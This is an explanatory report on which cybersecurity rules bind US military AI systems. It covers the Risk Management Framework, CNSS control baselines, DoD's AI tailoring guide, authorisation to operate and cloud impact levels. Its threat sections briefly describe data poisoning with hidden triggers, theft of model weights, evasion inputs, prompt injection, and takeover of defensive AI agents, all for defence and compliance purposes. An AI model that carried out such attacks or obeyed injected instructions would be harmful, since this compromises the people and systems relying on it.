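# Cybersecurity standards for military AI systems: which apply, which are mandatory and who must meet them

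## Military AI systems, security controls and what makes a rule binding

Military AI systems are computer systems that armed forces use for tasks such as recognising objects in images, defending networks or planning supply, and that learned at least part of the task from data. Cybersecurity standards for these systems describe how governments and suppliers should protect them from theft, tampering and disruption. Some standards are mandatory rules because a law, official instruction, authorisation decision or contract obliges someone to meet them. Others are voluntary frameworks, published methods that nobody must follow unless another instrument makes them binding.

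Most of the mandatory rules cover information systems in general. The US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has so many that CSIAC, a defence information centre for cybersecurity, publishes a chart of them. The edition of 4 November 2025 includes statutes, presidential orders, defence instructions and technical publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Only one title on the chart mentions artificial intelligence, and it is that of a strategy for adopting AI. Anyone securing a military AI system therefore starts with the general rules and works out how they apply to the AI.

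### The layers of an AI system and the attacks on them

An AI system consists of the data, the model, the software around it, the infrastructure it runs on and the interface through which people or other machines use it. DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) distinguishes only between the model and the "infrastructure layer" that hosts it, because the two go through different checks. The five-part division is better for seeing where an attacker can get in.

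Data comes first because the model learns from it. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts altered or mislabelled examples into the training set, and the model learns a false pattern. It may then misjudge a whole class of objects, or behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A buyer can also acquire a model that is already poisoned, and DoD lists poisoned datasets among the risks of purchasing AI. A model that keeps learning in service remains vulnerable to poisoning.

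Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can take the file, or can send the model many queries and train a substitute on the answers. Careful querying can reveal whether a given record was in the training data, which matters when the data was sensitive. An intruder can also tamper with the model by changing its weights. In a serialization attack, a saved model file carries hidden code that runs when someone loads it.

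The software around the model has the same weaknesses as any other software, especially in the outside libraries it uses. Compromised hosting is more serious because an intruder who controls the servers can read the model's weights, change its results or shut the system down. This risk is not specific to AI, since a badly configured cloud account exposes a model in the same way as any other stored file.

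An attacker can target a system through its interface without breaking in. An evasion attack uses input designed to mislead the model, such as a pattern painted on a truck so that an image model fails to recognise it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and a language model follows them as if its user had given them. Other attackers flood the system with junk input. DoD warns that an adversary can also send queries meant to make monitoring expensive.

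AI systems that can take actions pose greater security risks than those that only answer questions. The US Army wants software agents that read its network sensors and respond to intrusions automatically. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, quoted an Army official who feared that vulnerable agents would enlarge the area open to attack. An adversary who takes over the defending agents gains a way into the network.

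### Security objectives, controls and the people responsible

US law sorts these harms into three kinds. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. Stolen weights are a loss of confidentiality, poisoned data a loss of integrity, and a flooded interface a loss of availability. DoD says confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns for AI, but adds that a commander who needs an answer during an operation also needs the system to be running. Categorisation rates the harm each kind of loss would cause, and the rating determines the starting list of security controls.

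A security control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that a system must have, such as limiting each account to the access it needs or checking that nobody has altered a file. DoD draws its controls for AI from the same catalogue as its controls for other systems, and the guide marks whether each one applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. For a system in service, the contingency plan applies to the infrastructure, input validation applies to both, and the check that the system behaves predictably when it receives invalid input applies to the model.

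This borrowing works better for some attacks than for others. Access limits and encryption protect a file of weights much as they protect any valuable file. They do not stop the painted truck from fooling the model, because that attack arrives through the camera's normal input. To counter evasion, the defender has to test the model on hostile inputs and monitor its performance, and a general catalogue is less help with those tasks.

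Four roles recur in the rules:

- The **developer** builds or trains the model and prepares its data.
- The **operator** runs the system in service and monitors it.
- The **buyer** chooses the product and writes security terms into the contract.
- The **authorising official** is the senior person who formally accepts the system's security risk and allows it to run.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a military unit that trains its own model is both developer and operator. DoD does not make the authorising official responsible for how well the model performs, though performance results should inform the decision about risk. Teams need to know early who this official is, and *Risk Management*, a checklist page from DoD's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, includes this among its six self-assessment questions.

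### Levels of legal force

**Statute** ranks highest among the binding rules. Under the U.S. Code's *National security systems* provision, the head of an agency that operates or controls a national security system must ensure that it is protected in proportion to the harm that a compromise would cause. These are, broadly, systems used for intelligence, command, weapons, direct military missions or classified information. The agency head also bears the consequences of neglecting this duty, because the U.S. Code has the Director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, oversee agencies' compliance and enforce accountability for it. The statute affects suppliers only through what the agency requires of them.

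A **defence instruction** turns these broad duties into procedure. DoD Instruction 8510.01 sets out the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a seven-step process for securing and approving systems. Under it, no DoD system may begin operating without a valid authorisation. If a team has skipped steps or lacks evidence, DoD requires it to record the gaps in a plan of action and milestones, a tracked list of weaknesses still to fix, and limits the system to an authorisation with conditions. The Department of War (2025) announced a new scheme, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, on 24 September 2025, but CSIAC's chart still listed the instruction six weeks later.

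An **authorisation decision** applies these procedures to one system. If a scan finds a critical flaw that the team cannot repair before deployment, the authorising official can refuse authorisation, or can allow the system to run and document why the remaining risk is acceptable. Any conditions the official attaches bind only that system. Operators who ignore them risk losing the authorisation to operate (ATO), the formal permission the system needs to keep running. Losing the ATO is often the most immediate sanction for a project team.

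A **contract clause** can make a rule binding on private companies. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) contains the standard clauses for US defence contracts, and clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect certain defence information on their own networks. A company that fails to do so breaches its contract and can lose the work. If it misstates its compliance, it also risks a claim under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government.

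A contractor's duty under a contract clause is separate from the process for checking compliance. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that in July 2026 DoD suspended the next phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme for checking contractors' security, and with it a requirement for third-party checks. Contractors still had to meet the underlying security standard, assessing themselves while the government assessed a selection of them.

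**Guidance** explains how to meet duties that arise elsewhere. DoD's AI tailoring guide describes itself as guidance and lets teams choose which of its listed controls are appropriate and feasible. A team that ignores a recommendation breaks no rule, but the authorising official may then have less evidence and a reason to refuse authorisation. The guide often uses the word "must", usually beside a reference to an instruction. In those sentences the obligation comes from the instruction, so a team can check there whether it has a choice.

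A **voluntary framework**, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for managing the risks of AI, carries no penalty for noncompliance. The NIST framework's status is easy to misjudge because the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office lists it under "Resources and Links" in the same format as Instruction 8510.01, which DoD teams must follow.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

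The same publication can be optional for one organisation and compulsory for another, depending on whether some other instrument refers to it. This can happen in four ways.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, does not automatically apply to military systems. The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* (2020) provision tasks NIST with setting minimum requirements for federal systems "other than national security systems". The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for those systems, adopts the catalogue in its Instruction 1253. A DoD policy memorandum of 16 October 2023 orders the department's organisations to select and implement controls as that instruction sets out. The order also covers DoD's other systems, so it applies even to AI with no national security function.

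*A contract cites it.* NIST also publishes Special Publication 800-171, a set of requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that law or policy protects even though it is not classified. A defence contractor must follow the publication if its contract cites it, but a private firm with no government work can ignore it. CSIAC's chart lists Revision 3, but Harper found DoD enforcing Revision 2 in September 2026, so a contractor that simply downloads the newest edition may be working to the wrong requirements.

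*An authorising official demands it.* DoD acknowledges that no single set of criteria settles how much security evidence is enough for an AI model, and advises developers to agree with the authorising official on what they must prove at each stage. The official therefore has wide discretion and could, for instance, require tests against the techniques in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the research organisation MITRE. ATLAS would then be compulsory for that project, but a team under a different official might never use it.

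*A statute orders alignment with it.* Lawfare observed in February 2026 that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had come through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an online archive's copy of one provision, orders a DoD-wide policy on AI security that must address the "adoption of industry-recognized frameworks", but it names no frameworks. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is more specific. It requires DoD to build a security framework for the AI it acquires, to draw on NIST's 800 series "to the maximum extent feasible", and to impose the result on contractors through the DFARS or similar action. This is the slowest of the four routes because developers have nothing definite to comply with until DoD has written the policy or the clause.

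### The questions that decide which rules apply

The running example is a hypothetical model that flags vehicles in drone imagery so that military analysts know which frames to look at first. A contractor builds the model and trains it on controlled unclassified information (CUI). The finished system runs in a commercial cloud, and the analysts use it on a secret network.

Federal information security law covers systems that an agency runs and those that a contractor runs on its behalf, so DoD keeps its duties even if it outsources the imagery service. It is less clear which rules cover the contractor's own training network. Instruction 8510.01 covers environments used to develop models for DoD's use, while Instruction 8582.01 covers non-DoD systems that process unclassified, nonpublic DoD information. A company's in-house network could fit either description, so the contract should settle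 which one applies before training starts.

Which rules apply depends partly on the information the system holds. The training data is controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the contractor requirements apply. Once the model works on a secret network, the information is classified. Under the U.S. Code, any system protected at all times by procedures for classified information is a national security system. DoD also wants records of the training data's origin and reliability to help determine the finished system's category.

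A system can also gain the same legal status through its function. It qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic activities related to national security or the command of forces, if it involves equipment integral to a weapon, or if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission. The last criterion excludes routine business such as payroll and logistics management. A system that flags vehicles for intelligence analysts would very probably qualify, even on an unclassified network. If the model were moved onto the drone, a separate national policy on the cybersecurity of unmanned national security systems, listed in CSIAC's chart, would also apply. If the system were a weapon, DoD's directive on autonomy would apply as well.

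Security requirements depend on where the system is hosted. A server on a military base goes through the ordinary RMF process. A commercial cloud must also meet DoD's cloud requirements, which become stricter as the information becomes more sensitive. DoD treats the general federal cloud approval as equivalent to its own level for public information, but it requires additional controls for CUI and still more for secret workloads.

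The rules that apply depend partly on who built the system. A model that DoD trains in-house is subject only to DoD's instructions, while a contractor's model is also subject to contract clauses and raises questions about the supply chain. The imagery system involves two companies, the model builder and the cloud provider. Section 1513 could cover both, since it applies to firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI for DoD. But it defines a covered entity as one with a contract or other agreement *with DoD*. If the cloud provider has signed only with the model builder, the new requirements may reach it only through terms the builder passes on.

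## How the United States decides which security controls an AI system needs

DoD chooses security controls for an AI system much as it does for any other computer system. A team lists the information the system will hold, rates the harm that would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked it, looks up the controls that go with those ratings, and then adjusts those controls to suit the system. The team accounts for the features peculiar to AI mostly in that last step.

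The RMF applies to almost every project. CD&I, a DoD office that develops prototypes for special operations users, gives its vendors five yes-or-no questions, and a single yes brings a project under the RMF (CD&I, 2025). The questions include whether the product will handle federal data at any classification level and whether it will connect to a federal network. A vendor that ignores the RMF until the prototype is finished risks building a product that nobody is allowed to operate.

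### The legal test and the chain of instructions

A system counts as a national security system under section 3552 of *Title 44* of the U.S. Code if its function qualifies it or if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. The exception for routine business applies only to systems that would otherwise qualify as critical to a mission. A model that forecasts demand for spare parts is logistics software and normally falls outside the definition, but it would qualify if it ran permanently on a secret network. The imagery model from the running example also qualifies because it runs on a secret network.

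DoD systems start from the same control tables whether or not they are national security systems. DoD's general cybersecurity instruction, 8500.01, requires its organisations to categorise all their systems under Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), as Instruction 1253 is titled, adopts NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue with changes, and it prevails wherever the two differ for a national security system. A memorandum of 16 October 2023 extends its control tables to DoD's other systems. A DoD personnel office with an unclassified chatbot therefore starts from the same tables as an intelligence unit, while a civilian agency with an identical chatbot uses NIST's tables. CSIAC still listed Instruction 8500.01, Instruction 1253 and SP 800-53 on its chart of November 2025.

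Because DoD uses one set of tables, it doesn't have to settle the legal status of software each time it buys some. However, even ordinary tools then start with controls written for hostile conditions. CNSS bases its lists on the assumptions that these organisations face insider threats and that skilled, persistent attackers target their systems and may already be inside them. NIST does not make these assumptions in its civilian lists.

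### Three ratings instead of one

Civilian agencies rate a system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, then apply the highest of the three ratings to the whole system. A system rated high for confidentiality and low for the other two is therefore rated high overall and gets the full set of controls for high-rated systems, including those against outages.

CNSS keeps the three ratings separate and writes them as a string such as M-M-H. Its tables show which of the three objectives each control serves and the level at which it starts to apply, so a high rating for secrecy adds only the controls that protect secrecy at that level. CNSS does this because the starting list of controls then fits better and needs less adjustment.

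Each information owner sets the rating for their own type of information, and may work for a different organisation from the one running the system. The authorising official or a representative approves the outcome. Managers may not raise or lower a rating because they want stricter or looser controls. They must justify those changes later, for each control individually.

Vendors can easily miss the difference between one overall rating and three separate ones, because the introduction to the CD&I guide uses the civilian shorthand "low, moderate, or high impact systems". When CD&I requires a vendor to propose a categorisation, the vendor should confirm with the end user's security team that it needs three ratings.

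### Rating the imagery system

The federal scale defines low as a limited adverse effect, moderate as a serious one and high as a severe or catastrophic one. The team rates each type of information and then takes the highest value in each column. For the hypothetical imagery system, the result could look like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone imagery | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
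| Flags on frames | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Model weights | High | Moderate | Low |
| User accounts and logs | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Whole system** | **High** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

The weights alone justify a high confidentiality rating, because someone with a copy of the model could test camouflage against it in private until it stopped flagging the vehicles. They could then use the camouflage that worked on every vehicle they own, and the analysts would have no warning. A leaked batch of imagery would show an adversary where the drones have looked, which is serious, but the harm is more limited.

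Altered weights could push frames containing vehicles to the back of the queue, but the integrity rating is moderate because analysts can still open every frame. That rating would be hard to defend if the flags went straight to a weapon. Availability is low because analysts who lose the model can go back to working through the frames in order. An information owner whose unit no longer has enough analysts to do that could reasonably argue for moderate.

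Model weights are hard to place in the reference lists. NIST's guide to information types dates from 2008 and, as CNSS notes, does not cover specific national security or mission information. The team will almost certainly have to document weights as a new type and justify its own rating, so two programmes could rate similar models differently.

The rating can also change. DoD recommends that teams examine an AI system's output, at least at every re-authorisation, to see whether the system needs a different rating. For example, a year of flags might show which roads a military unit watches, even though a single flag reveals little.

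### From ratings to a list of controls

The ratings determine the baseline, which is the starting list of controls. The catalogue labels each control with letters for its family and a number, and adds a number in brackets for an enhancement to that control. For seven catalogue entries, the table compares a civilian system rated high overall with the imagery system rated high, moderate and low.

| Control | Purpose | Civilian, high | Imagery system |
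|---|---|---|---|
| SC-28(1) | Encrypt stored information | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7 | Detect unauthorised changes to software and information | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7(2) | Alert staff to such changes automatically | Yes | No |
| SC-12(1) | Keep information available if users lose their keys | Yes | No |
| SC-7(10) | Prevent data from leaving across the network boundary | No | Yes |
| SR-4 | Record where components and data came from | No | Yes |
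| AC-3(2) | Require two people to approve an action | No | No |

The separate ratings remove two controls here, and CNSS's assumptions about attackers add two others. The additions suit AI fairly well, because preventing data from leaving is the most direct network defence against the theft of weights, and provenance records help to trace poisoned data. Removing SI-7(2) suits it less well, because the team would want an alarm for a change to a weights file that might otherwise go unnoticed. The team can add the control back.

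CNSS explicitly excludes the processing of classified information from what its baselines cover and leaves it to an overlay, a ready-made set of adjustments. Each overlay begins with questions for deciding whether it applies. The imagery system runs on a secret network, so the overlay for classified systems applies. For example, the baseline does not include the control on connecting classified national security systems to other networks, and such an overlay is meant to fill gaps like this.

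Sources cite the overlays differently, so finding the right document takes some care. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list, *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, gives the document as Attachment 5 to "CNSSI No. 1253E", while CSIAC lists the overlays under "1253F". The 2022 instruction places them in Appendix E.

A privacy overlay probably also applies, because the system keeps user accounts and logs that identify people. A senior privacy official has to approve the decision to apply it. If new training images move up from an unclassified network, the overlay for connections between security domains is relevant too. If two overlays conflict, the authorising official, the privacy official and the owners of the system and the information resolve the conflict together.

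The team then tailors the baseline, starting with protection for the weights. Encryption protects them if someone steals the disk, but an administrator with the key can still read the file, and CNSS wrote its baselines on the assumption that such insiders exist. The team therefore adds AC-3(2), which it uses only to require a second person's approval before anyone exports the weights. No baseline includes this control at any level, so the team would not have found it by following the tables alone.

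The team's second change is to remove SC-15, a baseline control that restricts cameras and microphones used for conferencing. The imagery system is software on a server and has neither, and the team records this as the reason.

The team may remove that control because the risk is absent. CNSS forbids teams from removing a control just because they lack the money or skill to implement it. If the team could not afford to monitor data leaving the network, SC-7(10) would still apply, and the team would have to find a substitute safeguard or record the weakness in its plan of action, where the authorising official can see it. Teams also cannot remove a control that a law, regulation or policy requires. Where CNSS has set a value, such as 30 days to repair a known flaw, local policy may be stricter but not looser.

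### What the AI tailoring guide adds

None of these tables mentions an AI model. DoD's AI tailoring guide partly fills that gap. DoD issued the first version on 2 July 2024 and the second on 14 July 2025. The second version mainly added a set of controls to consider when assessing the model itself. The guide covers every AI system that DoD operates or that a contractor operates for it. It does not apply retroactively to systems in service, but DoD wants organisations to use it when they upgrade a system and in their annual control reviews. It does not cover model performance or zero trust, the approach in which a network keeps checking users and devices after they log in.

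The guide covers a system from acquisition and design through development, deployment and monitoring to disposal. For disposal, DoD tells teams to account for the weights, test results and software containers as well as the hardware, because people can still extract what a discarded model learned. Each of the other phases has two tables, one listing threats and broad remedies and the other listing controls.

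| Phase | Threats named | Controls listed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 1 | 15 |
| Development | 4 | About 200 |
| Deployment and use | 23 | About 120 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 |

DoD lists one threat for the first phase, a compromised supply chain. For development, it lists poisoning, unauthorised access, bad configuration and the theft of training data to build a substitute model. The deployment table is much longer and draws heavily on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which is based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. DoD relies on ATLAS to cover important parts of an AI system's exposure to attack, and it also used interviews with its own experts and earlier work on software security.

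The tables map threats to controls only loosely. The same paragraph of advice covers all 23 deployment threats, recommending configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. The control list that follows does not show which control addresses which threat, so a team worried about model theft has to work out for itself which of the 120 or so controls would help. Some entries in the tables are not attacks in themselves. "Verify Attack" is a step in an attack, and "Misconfiguration" is a weakness.

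The problem is clearest with evasion, such as painting a truck to fool the model. The deployment list includes input validation (SI-10), but the value that CNSS sets for this control concerns input that might carry "a crafted exploit toward executing some code or buffer overflow". A photograph of the painted truck is a valid image and would pass. Elsewhere in the guide, DoD calls for rigorous testing of models, including in contested conditions, which is far more likely to expose the weakness than any item on the list.

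The guide and the baseline also each omit controls that the other includes. The guide suggests several useful controls that no CNSS baseline contains. These include SR-4(3), a check that a delivered component is genuine and unaltered, which suits a weights file arriving from a contractor, and SI-20, or tainting, which means planting marked data so that the owner can tell if someone has stolen it. The guide's lists leave out SC-7(10), the control against data leaving the network, and include SI-7, the check for unauthorised changes, for development but not for deployment. DoD describes the tables as a starting point, and a team that treated the guide as a complete checklist would miss controls that the baseline already requires.

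### Sensible tailoring or a gap?

Teams may choose among the guide's items, but DoD says every system must still be assessed and authorised. The choice does not extend to the baseline, which contains many of the same controls. For example, the imagery team would gain nothing by ignoring the guide's advice to encrypt stored information, because the baseline already contains SC-28(1). Teams have a real choice only over items outside the baseline, such as SR-4(3) and tainting.

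DoD deliberately kept its approach to AI security loose. In 2024 David McKeown, then its chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that his team had written a control overlay for AI that was less prescriptive than usual. "It's a little bit more vague about what to look for," he said, "but it's a start." His description fits the tailoring guide, though he did not name it. At the same forum, MeriTalk reported, he said people "already despise" DoD's compliance guidance and argued that AI needed a "higher-level construct" such as NIST's AI framework. A speaker from the software company Elastic also warned that complicated standards could keep AI out of higher-security networks.

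In 2024 there was a decent case against making a long list of controls compulsory. Defences against attacks on models were immature, so the list would have produced a lot of paperwork for measures that might not work. Requiring every control for every system would also have been odd, because 34 of the roughly 200 development controls are general engineering principles.

The argument is weaker for attacks on the model itself. Checking a system against the baseline will reveal a missing access control, but no item in the baseline specifically requires a team to test whether small changes to an image defeat the model. If the team skips that test, the omission will be caught only if the authorising official knows enough to ask about it. Two units could therefore follow the rules and still deploy the same model after very different amounts of testing. A short set of mandatory minimum requirements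 for evasion, poisoning and theft of weights would close most of this fairly narrow gap and leave the rest of the guide optional.

Version 2 is well over a year old, and DoD promised further editions. CSIAC's chart of November 2025 names no AI overlay, and NIST began work on AI overlays for its own catalogue in 2025. An unpublished AI overlay may still exist, because CNSS keeps some overlays on a restricted site. CNSS tells organisations to check periodically for new overlays. A project team should also check DoD's Cybersecurity Knowledge Service, which requires a login, before it fixes its control list.

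### Encryption for national security systems

Whether a system legally counts as a national security system also matters when a team chooses its encryption. A separate policy, CNSSP-15, governs the use of public encryption standards in national security systems, and CSIAC still listed it in November 2025. The October 2023 memorandum extends CNSS's controls to all DoD systems, but it cannot make an ordinary system a national security system, because the statute defines that category.

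The CNSS control tables require encryption of stored and transmitted information even for systems rated low for confidentiality and integrity, while NIST's civilian baselines require it only from moderate up. The requirement for stored information covers "all system components and media", so it includes backup copies of the model's weights as well as the working file. Unclassified national security systems must manage their encryption keys under federal standards consistent with protocols that the National Security Agency (NSA) has approved.

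A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the public-key encryption that computers commonly use to agree on secret keys and sign files. On 2 December 2026, NSA called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption in national security systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected attacks to improve. Under NSA's published timetable, new purchases for these systems must comply with CNSA 2.0, its suite of approved algorithms, from 1 January 2027 unless NSA makes an exception.

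*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that leading AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. These disclosures are part of the background to NSA's call for a transition to post-quantum cryptography. NSA addressed the call to vendors as well as to owners and operators, and warned that delay would expose sensitive information, raise costs and disrupt critical systems.

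Two of NSA's reasons apply to the imagery system. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency had warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could store until they can read them. The weights are most exposed when the contractor sends them to the cloud, because the two ends usually agree on a key using the vulnerable methods. Regular retraining makes an old set of weights less valuable, but the imagery may stay sensitive for decades.

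NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Its call is only advice, and the binding dates come from the policy and the algorithm suite. A buyer signing a contract in December 2026 could still end up with hardware that cannot change its algorithms, so the contract should require the supplier to show that it can replace the algorithms without replacing the equipment.

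## How an AI system and its cloud host are authorised to operate

Once a team has chosen its controls, it has to build them, have an assessor check them and persuade the authorising official to accept the remaining risk. At DoD, the infrastructure that hosts an AI model needs an authorisation to operate (ATO), while the model itself needs only a security assessment, whose results go into the host's file. DoD can therefore replace a model much faster than it could authorise a new system, but a system can hold a valid ATO even if nobody has tested its model against a capable attacker.

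### From the security plan to the decision

Instruction 8510.01, the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), sets out seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. The select step ends with a security plan, which lists the chosen controls and explains any tailoring. The authorising official must approve the plan.

During implementation, the system owner puts the controls in place and updates the plan wherever the working system differs from it. For the imagery system, the plan requires a second person's approval before anyone exports the weights. If the cloud provider's software cannot enforce this requirement, the team has to record what it did instead.

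The authorising official then chooses an assessor who is independent enough for the job and approves the test plan. The assessor checks whether each control is in place, works as intended and achieves the desired result. The last of these is the hardest to check for AI, because input validation can work as designed and still let the painted truck through.

Assessors can use tests run by others as well as their own. DTE&A, DoD's office for developmental testing, tells programmes to use the results of government cyber tests in both the assessment and the authorisation decision. Repairs to the host can change how an AI model behaves, so DoD wants data scientists to retest the model after administrators fix the infrastructure.

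The owner fixes what it can and lists the remaining weaknesses in the plan of action and milestones, with planned fixes and deadlines. The authorising official receives this plan with the security plan and the assessment report. The official can grant an authorisation to operate (ATO), grant one with conditions, refuse, or issue an interim authorisation that allows only testing. The written decision completes the package, which another organisation can ask to see before accepting the system.

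The Department of Defense requires authorising officials to be government personnel with relevant expertise in the technology they approve. It also rates a system's risk by the most severe threat to any of its components. A well-defended server therefore does not lower the risk rating of an AI system whose model is easily fooled, but the official must know enough about models to recognise that threat.

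Monitoring starts once the system is running. The owner tracks changes, the assessor retests controls and the official can revise the decision. DoD expects a control review at least once a year, along with regular scans and quick patching of flaws that US Cyber Command announces. For AI, it also wants teams to watch for departures from the model's trained behaviour. An official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system, but has to justify doing so in the plan of action and in a formal exception to policy.

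### Where the system ends and what the model inherits

An ATO covers everything inside the authorisation boundary, which the authorising official determines. For the imagery system, the boundary would probably include the cloud account, the model and the analysts' interface. The drone feed comes from another system, so DoD requires an agreement that describes the connection. The agreement also helps network defenders, who might otherwise mistake the AI system's automated activity for an intruder's.

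The boundary is harder to draw around training. Someone could poison the imagery model on the contractor's network months before it reaches the cloud, and a check of the cloud account would not reveal it. A training environment that counts as a DoD system needs its own authorisation, perhaps from a different official. Whoever authorises the finished system should also ask for the training environment's assessment, because otherwise each official could reasonably assume that the other had checked the data.

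The model counts as technology below the system level and goes through DoD's "Assess Only" process, which produces evidence but no separate ATO. The evidence should include test results, purchase records, a change history and a software bill of materials (an inventory of the code components). If the team later moved the imagery model onto the drone, this evidence would go into the package for the drone's computer. If that computer had no package because DoD had assessed it only as a component, the evidence for both the model and the computer would go into the larger system's package.

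A model can inherit controls from its host, which spares the team from building and testing them again. The Department of Defense sorts controls into common ones, which another provider supplies, system-specific ones and hybrids of the two. The imagery team might divide its safeguards like this:

| Safeguard | Type | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and locks at the data centre | Common | Cloud host |
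| Encryption of stored files | Common | Cloud host |
| Access to the weights | Hybrid | Host enforces permissions, team sets them |
| Activity logs | Hybrid | Host records queries, team decides which look suspicious |
| Records of where training data came from | System-specific | Team and contractor |
| Tests with disguised vehicles | System-specific | Team |

The model inherits most of its protection against theft but almost none against deception, because a cloud provider cannot know how the model will classify a disguised vehicle. The hybrid controls, which both parties share, also need care because each party may assume the other is reading the logs.

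### Re-using another organisation's assessment

DoD organisations save time by accepting one another's security assessments, a practice they call reciprocity. The receiving official still has to decide whether the evidence fits the new use. DoD expects that review to cover the test results, the authorisation package, the acquisition records, and the process and team that developed the system.

Suppose a naval unit wants the imagery system to flag small boats. If the unit uses the same host, the evidence about encryption and accounts still applies almost unchanged. The tests with disguised trucks are of little use, because the navy's adversaries will disguise boats and the background will be water. The naval official could sensibly accept the host's assessment and ask for new tests of the model.

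Interviewed for the defence association AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert called reciprocity crucial for cutting duplicate work, but said a team still has to examine its dependence on the existing components and the risk that remains.

### Retrained models and the 30-day rule

The RMF calls for new work whenever a team significantly modifies a system. DoD advises that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, but the team must first complete the Assess Only process and should scan for vulnerabilities and insecure code each time. The authorising official makes the final decision, and should make a new one if the system's risk changes.

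Under this test, the imagery team could retrain its model every month on recent pictures without a new ATO, provided the data came from the same sources and the new version passed the same tests. But replacing it with a language model that also reads written reports would introduce a risk of prompt injection, which the old assessment would not cover. Sending the flags directly to a weapon would also change the risk, even if the model stayed the same.

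A model that keeps learning in service is harder to manage because it changes without a new release, so the team has no obvious point at which to check it. DoD treats when to stop learning as an operational risk decision, and wants teams to define the conditions for retraining before the system enters service. At that stage, a team could agree on a fixed set of tests, including adversarial ones, so that the official knows in advance which changes will need a decision.

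Political pressure for speed grew with the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. The department ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made the ability to do this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). The Secretary of War wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

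The 30-day rule is an order to one office and a criterion for purchases, and it does not exempt any model from assessment. The memorandum's wording on authorisation is less clear. It calls for eliminating "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation" and other things, which could mean removing whatever delays an ATO or treating the ATO itself as an obstacle. An accompanying order for faster reciprocity fits the first reading.

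The same memorandum creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive parts of Instruction 8510.01, which is not a statute, but not the statutory duty to protect national security systems. A team that receives a waiver should get it in writing and find out exactly which steps it covers.

Deploying a model within thirty days of its public release is plausible if the host is already authorised. Scans and an inventory of software components can be quick, and a team that packages its models in containers can return to the previous version if the new one has problems. Adversarial testing is harder to fit in, especially if suppliers release several models a year and testers have to start again each time. A buyer could gain time by writing pre-release access for testers into the contract.

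Earlier attempts to field technology quickly offer some evidence for caution. In *FY19 Cybersecurity*, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees tests of US military systems, found that rapid fielding of emerging technology was not delivering the desired benefits because its integration was immature. The finding predates today's AI models, but integration is also the task a team has least time for when it replaces a model every few months.

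### Cloud hosting and impact levels

A cloud host needs approval before a military team can build on it. Most providers start with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the US government's common security approval for cloud services. DoD then uses impact levels to decide what information the service may hold. There are four levels (2, 4, 5 and 6) because DoD merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4.

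| Impact level | Information | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information | FedRAMP approval, which DoD accepts through reciprocity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) and other non-public information | FedRAMP approval plus DoD's additional controls |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Stricter controls and separation |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Approval for secret workloads |

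The imagery system handles secret information, so its host needs level 6. On an unclassified network, the system would still very probably count as a national security system, so its host would need level 5. Someone who looked only at the training data might have chosen level 4.

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of DoD's shared technology, issues a provisional authorisation for the cloud service, but this does not authorise any system that runs on it. Under DoD's process, the military organisation that uses the service, the "mission owner", obtains an ATO from its own authorising official, who can rely on the provisional authorisation for the provider's share of the controls. The assessment of the model then goes into the same package. A supplier that advertises a "level 6 AI service" has therefore finished only part of the process.

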